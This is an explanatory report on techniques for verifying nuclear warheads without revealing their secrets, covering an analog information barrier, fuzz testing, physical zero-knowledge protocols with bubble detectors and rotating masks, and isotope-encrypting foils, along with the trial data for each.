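Kowitt and colleagues made an information barrier without a computer, using about 500 separate centimetre-scale components such as resistors, capacitors and single transistors. They tested it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. An inspector can X-ray each component, cut it open or test it on a bench. The components are common types that either side could buy for itself.

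The device measures how neutrons pass through an object. A generator fires 5,000 short bursts of neutrons a second, and a detector about 2 metres away counts those that get through. Fast neutrons arrive before slow ones, so the arrival time indicates a neutron's energy. Uranium-235 absorbs neutrons especially well at certain energies, called resonances. One is at 8.8 electronvolts, and neutrons of that energy arrive about 56 microseconds after the burst. The more uranium-235 is in the way, the fewer neutrons the detector counts at that moment.

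A full record of arrival times could reveal a great deal about the object, so the circuit discards most of it:

1. When the burst ends, a capacitor starts charging at a steady rate, and its voltage serves as a clock.
2. Two circuits compare this voltage with preset levels and open a gate from 54 to 58 microseconds after the burst.
3. While the gate is shut, a transistor diverts the detector's pulses to ground, so the rest of the circuit never receives them.
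4. While it is open, the pulses go through a filter that removes most gamma rays, and a row of 16 lights shows the number of neutrons in binary.

Only the 15 components of the gate carry the detector's full signal. This greatly helps the host, which is worried about leaks. It helps the inspector less, because a fault in any of the 500 components might falsify the count.

The operators then repeat the measurement with the gate open from 95 to 105 microseconds, where neither uranium-235 nor uranium-238 has a resonance. They divide the first count rate by the second, and this ratio falls as the amount of uranium-235 rises. Without the second measurement, a host could imitate uranium-235 with a material that absorbs neutrons at all energies.

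In the trial, a thin foil of 91.7% enriched uranium played the part of the genuine item. A plate of depleted uranium, which contains very little uranium-235, was the hoax object. On the last day the counts were:

| | Enriched uranium | Depleted uranium |
|---|---|---|
| On the resonance | 2,321 in 4,424 seconds | 1,383 in 2,207 seconds |
| Off the resonance | 3,713 in 2,645 seconds | 2,918 in 2,243 seconds |
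| Rates per second | 0.525 and 1.404 | 0.627 and 1.301 |
| Ratio of the rates | 0.374 | 0.482 |

Two measurements of the enriched foil taken two days earlier gave similar ratios, so the device recognised the genuine item consistently. The three measurements combined give a ratio of 0.372 ± 0.008 for enriched uranium, against 0.482 ± 0.016 for depleted uranium. The difference is 0.110 and its random error is √(0.008² + 0.016²), or 0.018, so the two ratios are about six standard deviations apart. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about once in a billion trials.

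The inspector sees the counts themselves instead of just a green or red light. Because the counts depend on how much uranium-235 is in the beam, the design also needs a foil of secret thickness to disguise them.

The six-sigma figure excludes the second of the three measurement days, when the neutron generator was unstable and count rates for identical arrangements differed by more than 15%. The operators measured the two time windows one after the other, so any change in the source between them distorted the ratio. On that day the raw ratios for the two objects were only about three standard deviations apart. Pooling the raw ratios from all three days still gives a gap of more than six standard deviations, so the result does not depend on excluding that day. But the team needed a digital instrument to correct the unstable data, and the design is meant to work without one. Kowitt and colleagues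 propose counting in both windows at once with a second analog channel.

The hoax was also easy to detect, since a fake made of partly enriched uranium would have a ratio closer to the genuine item's. If the gap were a quarter as wide, the device would need 16 times as much counting to reach the same confidence, or almost three days instead of about four hours and twenty minutes. The targets were simple foils and plates, and Kowitt and colleagues warn that the complicated shapes of real weapon components could lead to more wrongful rejections. They had no plutonium to test and haven't yet tried a hoax with the right material in the wrong shape. They also haven't worked out how to authenticate the detector, its power supply, the cables or the link to the generator. A dishonest host could tamper with any of these without touching the 500 components.

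The gate's settings need protection too, because small adjustable resistors determine when it opens and shuts. In a separate test, the team moved a narrow window step by step across a tungsten resonance, counted for 40 minutes at each step, and reproduced the resonance's shape. The test confirmed that the circuit is precise, but it also means that an inspector who could keep moving the window would gradually obtain the spectrum the barrier is meant to withhold. The host would therefore want to seal the resistors.

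### Testing what the machine does

An inspector can also look for changes in how the machine behaves, without examining its parts. Vavrek and colleagues adapted fuzz testing, which software engineers have used since the late 1980s to find bugs by feeding programs random inputs. In differential fuzz testing, their version, the inspector runs the equipment many times with random settings and records the results before handing it to the host. When the equipment comes back, the inspector repeats the same sequence, which the host has never seen, and compares the two sets of results. This tests the detector, firmware and software together, whereas a hash of the main program would miss a change to another file that the program relies on.

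For their trial, Vavrek and colleagues connected a sodium iodide detector to a small Linux computer and measured a caesium-137 source 100 times. They varied the detector's amplification and pulse timing at random, and in one trial the computer's clock as well. They compared each spectrum with its earlier counterpart using a form of χ² that comes out near 1 when only random error separates the two. Then they tampered with the software in two ways and repeated the runs:

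| Type of tampering | Alarm limit | Alarms without tampering | Alarms with tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifies data only at the hour of the inspection | 2 | 0 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
| Adjusts data to hide a change in the total count | 4 | 1 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

The method detected both. It caught the first because the random clock settings covered three hours, so about a third of them fell within the hour when the tampering was active. A hidden program triggered by only one setting in a hundred would have a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of going unnoticed in all 100 runs. A program triggered only by weapons material would never react to caesium.

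False alarms are also a problem, because they could lead an inspector to accuse an honest host. If each comparison has a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm, a series of 100 has about a 10% chance of producing at least one. Vavrek and colleagues had to set a higher limit in the second trial, probably because changes in the surroundings shifted the detector's response, even though they ran both series in the same place within a few hours. A real inspector might have to compare results obtained weeks apart in different countries.

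Fuzz testing suits open instruments better than information barriers. Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that a barrier reduces its data to between one and six bits (a single green or red light is one bit), so tampering that alters the spectrum without changing a light would go unnoticed. Devices such as TRIS also give the user few settings to vary, for security reasons. And a host may refuse to return the machine after it has measured a warhead. The inspector could instead run the second series of tests just before the measurement, provided the host has no chance to interfere afterward.

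### What the simple machines give up

A device with fewer functions is easier to check but harder to adapt. To measure a different resonance, someone has to alter the analog barrier's hardware, whereas a computer needs only new settings or a new program. Negus, Goss and colleagues (2024) write in *A Software-Based Information Barrier for Nuclear Arms Control* that custom hardware usually limits how much processing a barrier can do and where it can do it. This inflexibility may hardly matter for a treaty that relies on one agreed measurement for many years. But a treaty covering many types of warhead might need several different measurements, and the two sides would have to check the hardware again after each change.

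Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, prefer to keep the flexibility and divide the work of building the machine. The host supplies the hardware that processes the secret data, and the inspector supplies the firmware that runs on it. Each side also brings its own unit for communicating with the machine. This gives the host little reason to fear a hidden transmitter and the inspector little reason to fear a hidden switch in the program. But the inspector still has to check that the host's hardware runs the program faithfully, and the host has to check that the program doesn't hide secrets in the permitted answer. The analog barrier has no program, so it needs neither check.

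## Can two warheads be compared without recording what either contains?

Almost every machine described so far records a sensitive measurement and then relies on electronics to keep it secret. In 2012 Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston of Princeton and Boaz Barak of Microsoft Research proposed a way to compare two warheads without recording the secret. Their method, a physical zero-knowledge comparison, arranges the measurement so that the data show only whether two objects match. If it works, both sides can look at all the data, so they don't need a sealed computer to hide them.

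### A proof that reveals nothing else

The idea comes from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Ordinary proofs usually reveal more. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, give the example of proving that a number is not prime. The natural way is to write down its factors, which also reveals what they are. A zero-knowledge proof replaces the written argument with a series of random challenges. A liar can't prepare good answers to all of them, and an honest person's answers contain nothing that the questioner couldn't have made up alone.

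A paper by the Princeton team in the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management's *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014) explains the warhead version with marbles. The host has two cups and wants to prove that they hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number, which is between 1 and 100. In private, it fills two buckets, each with 100 marbles minus the secret number. The inspector then chooses which cup to pour into which bucket, and counts the marbles in each bucket. If the cups hold 30 marbles each, the buckets start with 70 and both totals are 100. The totals would be the same for any other secret number, so the inspector learns nothing about it.

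Now suppose the host is lying, and the cups hold 30 and 40. It can fill the buckets with 70 and 60 and hope that the inspector pairs them so that both totals are 100. The other pairing gives 90 and 110, which exposes the lie. The host can't predict which pairing the inspector will choose, so it has a 50% chance of being caught in each round. Over five rounds, with freshly filled buckets each time, the inspector's chance of catching it is 1 − (½)⁵, or about 97%.

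### Bubbles in place of marbles

When the objects are warheads, neutrons take the place of the marbles. A generator fires fast neutrons (14 million electronvolts) through the object towards an array of detectors. Thick or dense parts stop more of them, so the counts form a shadow picture, or radiograph, of what is inside. A radiograph of a warhead is highly secret.

The 2012 version needed a hypothetical detector that kept only some of the digits of each count. A year later, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston replaced it with an existing device, the bubble detector. This is a glass tube of gel holding thousands of tiny liquid droplets that are hotter than their boiling point but have not boiled. When a fast neutron strikes a droplet hard enough, the droplet turns into a visible bubble and stays that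 way. The tube has no electronics that a host could rig or an inspector could tap. Exposing it again later adds bubbles to the earlier total, as the method requires.

An inspection with one reference item and one test item goes as follows:

1. The inspector picks the reference item, for example from a deployed missile. The two sides put both items in sealed containers and bring them to the inspection site.
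2. They agree on a total, *N*, which is the number of bubbles a detector would collect if nothing stood in the beam.
3. The inspector announces the angle from which to measure the items and the detector positions to use.
4. In private, the host exposes two arrays of bare detectors to neutrons until they hold the complement of the reference item's radiograph. Where the host expects the item to let through enough neutrons for *T* bubbles, it preloads *N* − *T*.
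5. The inspector chooses at random which array goes behind which item. Opaque covers hide the bubbles.
6. Each side checks the neutron dose with its own monitor during the exposure.
7. The two sides uncover the detectors and count. If the items match, every detector ends up at about *N*.

Suppose *N* is 5,000 and *T* is 1,200 for a detector behind a thick part of the reference item. The host preloads 3,800 bubbles, and a genuine item adds 1,200, bringing the total to 5,000. A hoax object that lets through enough neutrons to create 1,500 bubbles brings the total to 5,300.

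### Why the noise must hide too

Neutrons arrive at random, so a detector that should collect 5,000 bubbles will seldom collect exactly 5,000. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the mean, or about 71 bubbles here. The hoax object's count of 5,300 is therefore about four standard deviations too high. With 367 detectors, as in the Princeton simulations, chance would produce a deviation that large in some detector only about once in a hundred exposures of a genuine item.

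The random scatter in the totals could reveal the secret. Suppose a host selected only tubes with exactly 3,800 bubbles. The totals would still average 5,000, but only the last 1,200 bubbles would vary, so the standard deviation would be √1,200, or about 35. An inspector who saw enough totals could measure the standard deviation and square it to recover the secret number.

The host avoids this by leaving the preload's own randomness alone. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count, and its mean is the sum of their means:

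Poisson(*N* − *T*) + Poisson(*T*) = Poisson(*N*)

Neither the average nor the scatter depends on the secret *T*. The inspector could have produced the same data without any measurement, by drawing random numbers with a mean of 5,000. This is precisely what zero knowledge means here, and it holds only if the host preloaded the tubes honestly and the object matches.

The formula also assumes that old and new bubbles look the same. Neutrons can make a detector slightly radioactive, and fresh radioactivity might let someone distinguish the last exposure from the preload. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) therefore let the inspector count bubbles but not measure the detectors' radioactivity.

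### What a cheating host can expect

With more than two objects, the inspector can catch a cheating host in fewer rounds. *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015) describes a film version in which the host prepares 26 negatives for 26 objects and the inspector assigns them at random. If one object is a fake with its own matching negative, the two have a 1 in 26 chance of being paired, so the inspector catches the host 96% of the time in a single round.

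More generally, if *s* of *n* objects are fakes and the host prepares *s* matching preloads, it succeeds when all the fakes get those preloads. The chance is one divided by the number of ways to choose *s* objects out of *n*. For ten objects, one of them the reference item:

| Fakes among the ten | Chance that every object gets its own preload |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 45 |
| 5 | 1 in 252 |
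| 9 (all except the reference item) | 1 in 10 |
| 10 (including the reference item) | Certain |

Philippe and colleagues assume that a cheating host would cheat on nine items, since this is no riskier than cheating on one. They also allow for mismatches that the measurement misses. If it misses one in ten, the host's chance of escaping detection in a single round rises from 10% to 19%. A second round with new preloads and a new random choice would cut this to about 4%.

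The host could also preload both detectors with 3,650 bubbles, halfway between the right numbers for the genuine item and the hoax object in the example above. The totals would be 4,850 and 5,150, regardless of which detector the inspector used on which item. Each is only about two standard deviations from 5,000, which is weak evidence from a single detector. But the same errors would recur in every round, and after four rounds the averages would be more than four standard deviations off. Philippe and colleagues likewise expect repeated tests to expose this strategy.

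Repeating measurements makes an honest host more likely to fail at least one. If a genuine item fails by chance in 5% of measurements, two genuine items measured five times each have a 40% chance of at least one failure. The Princeton team planned to retest any item that failed. Each warhead measurement may take from tens of minutes to hours, whereas a computer can repeat a cryptographic challenge in seconds.

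### From a simulated test object to metal cubes

The team first tried the method in computer simulations, the best known of which appeared in *Nature* in 2014. The target was the British Test Object, a set of concentric shells and rings about 19 centimetres across that weapons laboratories use to calibrate imaging systems. It contains 7.75 kilograms of tungsten but no nuclear material. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) summarises the simulations, which used an *N* of 5,000. In one hoax, the team replaced all the tungsten rings with lead. In another, they removed 543 grams of tungsten, a tenth of the outer ring and 7% of the total.

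The inspector needs more bubbles to detect a smaller fraud. According to the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management paper, an *N* of 1,000 can be enough when the host removes or replaces a large amount of material. A 95% chance of catching a host that replaces only 7% of the tungsten with lead may require 32,000. The random error in each detector is about 3% at 1,000 bubbles and about 0.6% at 32,000.

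Philippe and colleagues ran an experiment at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory in which a pattern of 2-inch aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium hood served as the warhead, with seven bubble detectors in a row behind it. The team radiographed the reference pattern ten times, preloaded the detectors with its complement, and then measured the same pattern and four altered ones. Each measurement took ten exposures of about four minutes, for an *N* of 1,191.

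They scored each result with χ², the measure of disagreement that Kütt and Glaser's Apple computer also used. For a genuine item and seven detectors, the score should be around 7:

| Pattern under the hood | χ² | Chance of a score this high from a genuine item |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Reversed from left to right | 453 | Less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | 133 | Less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
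| One steel cube removed | 88 | About 3 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced by aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The method clearly caught the first three hoaxes, but the last was borderline. If the two sides had agreed to let no more than 1% of genuine items fail, the limit would have been 18.5 and that hoax would have passed. Philippe and colleagues recommend a stricter test or repeated measurements for differences this small. More neutrons would help, but at the rate of this experiment, reaching 32,000 bubbles would take about 18 hours for each item and angle.

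The noise in the trial also contained a little secret information. The host's ten radiographs of the reference pattern had random errors that carried over into the preloads, so the expected variance at each detector was 2*N* plus the reference item's secret count. Seven readings are far too few to extract that count, but before a long series of inspections the host would have to reduce this part of the noise by taking more radiographs.

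Bubbles at the front of a tube hide those behind them, so the team photographed the tubes from several angles, counted the bubbles with commercial software and corrected for the overlap. This step uses a computer, but by then, if the items match, the tubes hold nothing secret and the inspector can recount the bubbles with other equipment.

The experiment used no nuclear material and tested only one angle and one neutron energy. A beam of fast neutrons shows shape well but is less good at distinguishing isotopes. The Princeton team proposed adding detectors to the side to pick up neutrons from fission inside the object. Replacing uranium-235 with uranium-238 roughly halves the fission the beam causes. Reactor-grade plutonium responds to the beam much as weapons-grade plutonium does, but it emits many more neutrons of its own, which the same detectors could count with the beam off.

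### One detector and a rotating mask

At Sandia, a group under the physicist Peter Marleau looked for a way to get the same cancellation without a preload. Their device, CONFIDANTE, has a neutron detector at the centre of a rotating cylinder of polyethylene, a plastic that blocks many of the neutrons. One half of the cylinder has a pattern of openings, and the other half has the same pattern with openings and plastic swapped. The two objects stand on opposite sides of the cylinder, and the detector counts the neutrons they emit themselves.

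In the simplest case, half the cylinder is open and half is solid. If each object sends the detector 100 neutrons a minute through the open half and 40 through the solid half, the detector counts 140 a minute whichever way the cylinder faces. If the second object is 20% stronger, the detector counts 148 when the opening faces the first object and 160 when it faces the second, so the rate goes up and down as the cylinder turns. A finer pattern makes the rate vary for differences in shape as well as strength. A steady rate means a match, and the detector never records either object separately.

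*Proof of concept demonstration of CONFIDANTE* (Marleau, Krentz-Wee and Schuster, 2018) describes a test at Lawrence Livermore with two hollow hemispheres of plutonium oxide. When both faced the detector, the counts over 25 hours varied no more than chance would produce. When the team turned one hemisphere by 90 degrees, the variation after 15 hours was too large to attribute to chance.

The 2018 paper proposed letting the inspector watch the data as they came in. The *COGNIZANT Final Summary Report* (Marleau, 2025) describes a newer procedure, for CONFIDANTE and a gamma-ray version called COGNIZANT, that shows the inspectors less. The two sides replace the computer with a simple counter that has two alarms. The inspectors examine the equipment, test it with a neutron source, and set the alarms to the agreed minimum and maximum. The hosts then turn the mask to one position after another,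 and the inspectors start each count and see whether an alarm goes off, but not the number counted.

The counter is therefore a small information barrier, though much easier to check than a computer. The hosts also choose the mask positions. A dishonest host could look for positions at which a fake gives nearly the right total, and the inspectors might not notice, because they can check only that the mask has moved. Letting the inspectors pick some of the positions would make this harder.

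Sweany, Marleau and colleagues tested the procedure in twenty laboratory trials, reported in *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (2025). The objects were small radiation sources that a machine moved in circles, so that each looked like a ring on average. In the mismatched pairs, one ring had a radius 2 centimetres larger than the other. The alarms went off for these pairs about as often as the team's model had predicted.

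In August 2025 the Sandia team took both devices to Pantex and measured two "nuclear explosive-like assemblies", which had no high explosives or electrical parts. According to Marleau, the data showed both a match and a mismatch, with neutrons and with gamma rays. If Pantex had no identical pair, the plan allowed the team to test for a match by measuring one assembly twice. That would be an easier test than comparing two real warheads, which differ slightly in manufacture and age.

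### What still needs trust

In the abstract of the technical report *A Zero Knowledge Protocol For Nuclear Warhead Verification*, the method's inventors claim that sensitive information "is never measured so does not need to be hidden". On 3 September 2014 a panel of specialists in radiation detection, cryptography and arms control met at Sandia to examine this claim. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) set out the panel's conclusions in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*.

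The panel's main objection was that a match proves only that the objects are alike. Empty containers would all match one another, so the initialization problem remains. The method also adds to the difficulty because the reference item has to be present at every inspection, which means somebody has to guard a real warhead for as long as inspections continue. A device such as TRIS can store a template, after which the reference item is no longer needed. *Zero-Knowlege Protocol for Nuclear Verification of Arms Reduction Treaties* (Goldston, 2024) describes a version in which the inspector selects several warheads from the deployed stock and the host adds others from storage. All of them are due for dismantlement, and the measurements have to show that they are identical.

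With CONFIDANTE, the inspector can compare items in a chain, A with B and then B with C, and add a trusted warhead later. Confidence in the trusted warhead then extends to every item linked to it. But small differences can add up along the chain. If each comparison misses a difference of 1%, the tenth item may differ from the first by almost 10%.

Glaser and colleagues themselves consider the preload as sensitive as the warhead design, because anyone who knows *N* and the preload can work out the radiograph by subtraction. The host therefore prepares the tubes alone and keeps them covered until after the exposure. In R&D World's *Overcoming the Trust Barrier in Nuclear Weapons Verification Measurements* (2017), Marleau argues that an inspector kept away from so much of the process will find it hard to trust the result. In his 2025 report, he concludes that the physical parts the host must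 keep out of sight are still an information barrier.

He is right about the secrecy, but the inspector is in a better position than with a sealed computer. The random choice punishes a host that fills the tubes dishonestly, and the inspector can examine the tubes once they are no longer secret. A host might, for instance, supply tubes with 5,000 permanent bubbles that do not respond to neutrons, so that every item passes. To catch this, Philippe and colleagues let the inspector choose tubes to put under pressure, which turns real bubbles back into droplets, and then expose them to neutrons again. The inspector also keeps spare tubes from the same batch to test at home. These checks work only if nobody can swap the tubes between the random choice and the count, so the tubes need a chain of custody too.

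The panel also asked how the inspector could know that a measurement had taken place. If the host fills every tube to *N*, uses empty containers as the objects, and keeps the beam from reaching the detectors, the result looks perfect. An independent neutron monitor helps guard against this. Marleau and colleagues suggested letting the inspector bring an object that ought to fail, but they had no way to show the failure without exposing part of the preload.

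Newer designs try to replace the tubes with something faster. In *Real-Time Zero-Knowledge-Protocol Radiography for Warhead Verification*, Goldston, Gläser and colleagues propose projecting the radiograph onto a glowing screen and using a half-silvered mirror to add a printed complement of the image, so that a camera sees only the uniform sum. In *Zero-Knowledge Protocol Imaging for Future Arms Control Treaties*, Gilbert, Fiedler and colleagues (2024) put a physical mask directly on the screen. Both give a result in real time, but the print or mask contains the same secret as the preload, so the host has to guard it in the same way.

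### What a failed match gives away

Secrecy is guaranteed only when the two objects match, because the data otherwise show how they differ. In the second Livermore test, Marleau and colleagues used 48 hours of counts to reconstruct an image showing where one hemisphere had more plutonium than the other. The inventors see this as a deterrent, since a host that presents a fake risks exposing its own secrets.

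But an honest host can reveal information by mistake. In the example with an *N* of 5,000 and a *T* of 1,200, suppose the neutron generator fails to start. The detector stays at 3,800, and the inspector can subtract that from 5,000 to get 1,200. Repeating the subtraction across the whole array gives the complete radiograph. If the host places the object slightly to one side, the errors trace the outlines of its parts.

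Smaller errors reveal the secret image gradually, over many measurements. If the dose is 1% too low every time, this detector ends up 12 bubbles short on average, which nobody would notice beside a random error of 71. A detector behind a thinner part, where *T* is 4,000, ends up 40 short. After a hundred such measurements, the random error in each average falls to about 7, and the two detectors look clearly different. Across all the detectors, the average shortfalls form a faint copy of the secret image. Marleau and colleagues warned of this kind of gradual leak, and Marleau later found a related one in CONFIDANTE, where the count fluctuates slightly as the edges of the mask pass in front of the detector.

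One remedy is for the host to discard the positions by mixing up the tubes before anyone counts them. The inspector then sees the totals but not which part of the object each belongs to. The test still works, because a genuine item should give *N* everywhere. The panel thought this might solve much of the problem, but was not sure that the spread of the totals would be harmless. For CONFIDANTE, the equivalent is not to record the angle of the mask.

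Glaser and Goldston suggested letting the host look at the result before releasing it. The two sides would first photograph the tubes on film and leave it undeveloped, so that the inspector could later detect any tampering. The host would then check the tubes in private and, if it found nothing sensitive, hand them over for the inspector to compare with the developed film. This protects an honest host from its own mistakes, but a cheating host that lost the random draw could also refuse to release the tubes and blame the alignment. The inspector could not tell whether the excuse was true, so the two sides would have to limit refusals or count each one as a failed test.

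## Can a secret foil hide a warhead's contents, and how much still leaks out?

The Princeton preload is the exact complement of a warhead's radiograph, so the host has to guard it as closely as the design. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed masking the measurement with a foil that carries no warhead secret of its own. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016) describes a beam that passes through the warhead and then strikes the foil, which contains some of the same isotopes as the warhead in amounts that only the host knows. The inspector may look at all the data, but the data depend on both the warhead and the foil.

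Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 particles of the right energy enter the warhead, 40% of them get through, and the foil converts 1% of those into counts. The inspector records 400. A warhead that lets through 20%, with a foil that converts 2%, would also give 400, so the inspector can't work out from the count alone how much the warhead lets through. But if the first foil stays in place and the host presents a hoax object that lets through 60%, the count rises to 600. The inspector can tell that the two objects differ, but not what either contains.

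This works only if the foil is the same for the reference item and the item under test. A host that could change the foil between the two measurements could fake a match, so both sides have to keep it in joint custody.

Kemp and colleagues claimed that their system could check a warhead's structure and composition "to arbitrary precision" without revealing either. FAS's *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* quotes a tweet in which Kemp called it "the first unspoofable warhead verification system for disarmament treaties". Later MIT papers make smaller claims.

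### Gamma rays that only one isotope absorbs

The 2016 design relies on nuclear resonance fluorescence. A nucleus can absorb a gamma ray whose energy almost exactly matches one of its own energy levels, and it soon gives the energy off again as new gamma rays. The levels differ from isotope to isotope. A measurement has four steps:

1. Electrons strike a metal target and produce gamma rays with a wide range of energies.
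2. The gamma rays pass through the object. Each isotope in it removes some of those at its own energies, which leaves narrow gaps in the beam.
3. The beam strikes the foil. An isotope in the foil can absorb only at the energies where the object has already left gaps, so the deeper the gaps, the less the foil fluoresces.
4. Germanium detectors record the foil's fluorescence. Lead shields stop them from recording the object directly.

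A lower peak therefore means more of that isotope in the object. The inspector can also tell from the peaks that the foil contains the isotopes in question. A foil without those isotopes would give the same result for every object.

Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, tried this on stand-ins for warheads. Their reference item was a stack of depleted uranium plates between two layers of plastic, which represented the explosives. In the hoax object, lead replaced the uranium. The lead had almost the same weight per square centimetre, so the swap would probably not have shown up in an ordinary X-ray image. The team also built a second set with twice as much metal. Each object took about an hour to measure.

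| Object | Uranium counts per unit of beam | Standard deviations from the reference item |
|---|---|---|
| Thin reference item | 87.9 ± 4.6 | |
| The same item, measured again the next day | 99.4 ± 4.8 | 1.7 |
| All uranium replaced by lead | 140.8 ± 4.8 | 7.9 |
| The same hoax, measured again | 153.4 ± 4.8 | 9.8 |
| Thick reference item | 59.0 ± 3.4 | |
| All uranium replaced by lead | 109.9 ± 3.4 | 10.7 |
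| Half the uranium replaced by lead | 84.6 ± 4.5 | 4.6 |

With an alarm limit of three standard deviations, the test cleared the genuine item and caught every hoax. Vavrek and colleagues suggest a limit of five for parties that mainly want to avoid false accusations, but the half-lead hoax would then have passed.

When the measurements were repeated, the genuine item gave 13% more counts and the lead hoax 9% more, mainly because the beam had changed. The random error in a one-hour measurement is large enough to hide such a drift. Counting nine times as long would cut that error to a third, so the same 13% change would exceed five standard deviations and set off an alarm. Longer counting therefore helps only if the beam is also made steadier.

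The stand-ins were also much thinner than real warheads. Vavrek and colleagues estimated how long the test would take on six warhead models from the open literature if the host had replaced a whole component with lead. Based on their figures, the experiment's three detectors and weak beam would need about two hours for the easiest model and more than a year for the hardest. A purpose-built plant costing about $5 million, with 30 detectors and a beam 200 times as strong, would take 15 to 20 minutes per object and angle for one of the thick uranium models and about five hours for the hardest plutonium one.

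Those times include only the moments when a detector is free to record. Vavrek and colleagues expect the stronger beam to keep the detectors busy with earlier signals about 90% of the time. Unless the plant has better detectors or more of them, the 15 to 20 minutes would become about three hours, and the five hours would become two days.

### What the full spectrum reveals

The 2018 experiment tested how well the method detects hoaxes but did not test how well it protects secret information. Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not a zero-knowledge proof, because the inspector receives a whole spectrum rather than only a verdict.

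An inspector may be able to work out the foil's thickness by comparing two peaks in the same spectrum. If the peaks come from the same isotope and have nearly the same energy, most of the unknowns, such as the strength of the beam and the efficiency of the detectors, affect both about equally. Dividing one peak by the other cancels these unknowns and may leave a number that depends mainly on the foil's thickness. An inspector who knows the thickness can then estimate how much of the isotope is in the warhead.

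The proposed remedy is to put extra plates in front of the object, made of the same materials and again of secret thickness. The inspector can then work out only the total for warhead and plates, which gives an upper limit for the warhead. The foil no longer has to be secret, so the inspector can examine it for tricks. The team left the plates out of the experiment because the plates would have weakened the beam. Most of the recorded gamma rays also lie outside the peaks, and Vavrek and colleagues say that a vital next step is to study thoroughly what this background reveals.

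### Neutrons and a new filter for every angle

The MIT group then tried slow neutrons, which isotopes absorb at characteristic energies in much the same way. In *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena*, Hecla and Danagoulian (2018) simulated a test that used an intricate mask matched to the object, and described the result as a physical zero-knowledge proof. Engel and Danagoulian simplified the design by replacing the mask with a plain filter and the imaging system with a single detector. They tested their version with a real beam, but expressly do not claim that it is zero-knowledge.

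The experiment used an accelerator at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute that produces short bursts of neutrons, and a detector 15 metres away that records when each neutron arrives. Molybdenum and tungsten stood in for plutonium-239 and plutonium-240. The reference item was a cylinder, nine-tenths molybdenum and one-tenth tungsten by length. Each measurement took about five minutes and produced a spectrum of about 1,200 energy bands. If two objects match, their χ² score should be close to the number of bands, give or take about 50.

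| Object compared with the reference item | Angle | χ² | Bands | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half molybdenum, half tungsten | 0° | 5,491 | 1,198 | Reject |
| One-tenth molybdenum | 0° | 10,957 | 1,175 | Reject |
| Box with the right layers | 0° | 1,196 | 1,216 | Accept |
| The same box | 45° | 1,532 | 1,225 | Reject |
| The same box | 90° | 1,823 | 1,245 | Reject |
| Identical cylinder | 0° | 1,140 | 1,218 | Accept |
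| Identical cylinder | 45° | 1,124 | 1,224 | Accept |
| Identical cylinder | 90° | 1,234 | 1,245 | Accept |

One angle is not enough because, head-on, the beam crossed exactly the same thickness of each metal in the box as in the cylinder, and only turning the box exposed it. Earlier MIT work suggests that two or three angles are enough if the inspector picks them at random at the time of the inspection. However, rotation can't distinguish two round shells with equally thick walls but different diameters if the beam always passes through the centre. Engel and Danagoulian therefore want the inspector to shift the object sideways at random as well.

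Each new angle needs a new filter. Suppose the inspector finds that the beam crossed 70 millimetres of metal in total at one angle and 77 at another. If the filter was the same, the object must be 7 millimetres thicker in the second direction, and the inspector could work out its shape from enough such differences. Changing the filter prevents this, because the extra 7 millimetres could then come from either the object or the filter.

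Engel and Danagoulian simulated a plutonium component behind a 1.8-kilogram plutonium filter to see how much an inspector could infer from a single reading. The inspector could only place the component's mass somewhere between zero and far more than could safely exist in one piece. Components with quite different isotopic mixes also gave the same spectrum when the filter's mix made up the difference. The inspector might still be able to rule out one possible shape, but making the filter 6.8 centimetres thick instead of 6 would prevent this and lengthen the measurement by about 10%. Because heat broadens the absorption lines, a component warmer than its filter might also leak information, but the team estimated this effect at less than a tenth of a percent.

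In the same simulations, five minutes was enough to detect reactor-grade plutonium or a change of about 2 millimetres in size. Detecting a change of 0.1 millimetres would take 400 times as much data, which a stronger beam and a shorter flight path could deliver in about two hours. Such precision may be unwelcome, because genuine components also vary slightly in manufacture. The size of this variation is secret, so only the weapons laboratories can say where the limit should be.

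In the neutron version, the host would also have to remove the plutonium component from the warhead first, because explosives stop nearly all slow neutrons. This adds a step to the chain of custody.

Kowitt and colleagues think a full spectrum contains too much information for anyone to prove that it holds no secrets, even with an encrypting foil, so their analog barrier keeps only two counts.

### Putting a number on what an inspector learns

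Each of these teams argued for the secrecy of its own method in its own way, which makes the methods hard to compare. Macdonald and Kemp (2018), in *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols*, propose a common measure. They describe the inspector's knowledge as a set of probabilities, one for each value that a secret property might have, and ask how far a measurement moves those probabilities towards the truth:

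learning = sum over all values of (true probability) × log₂(belief after ÷ belief before)

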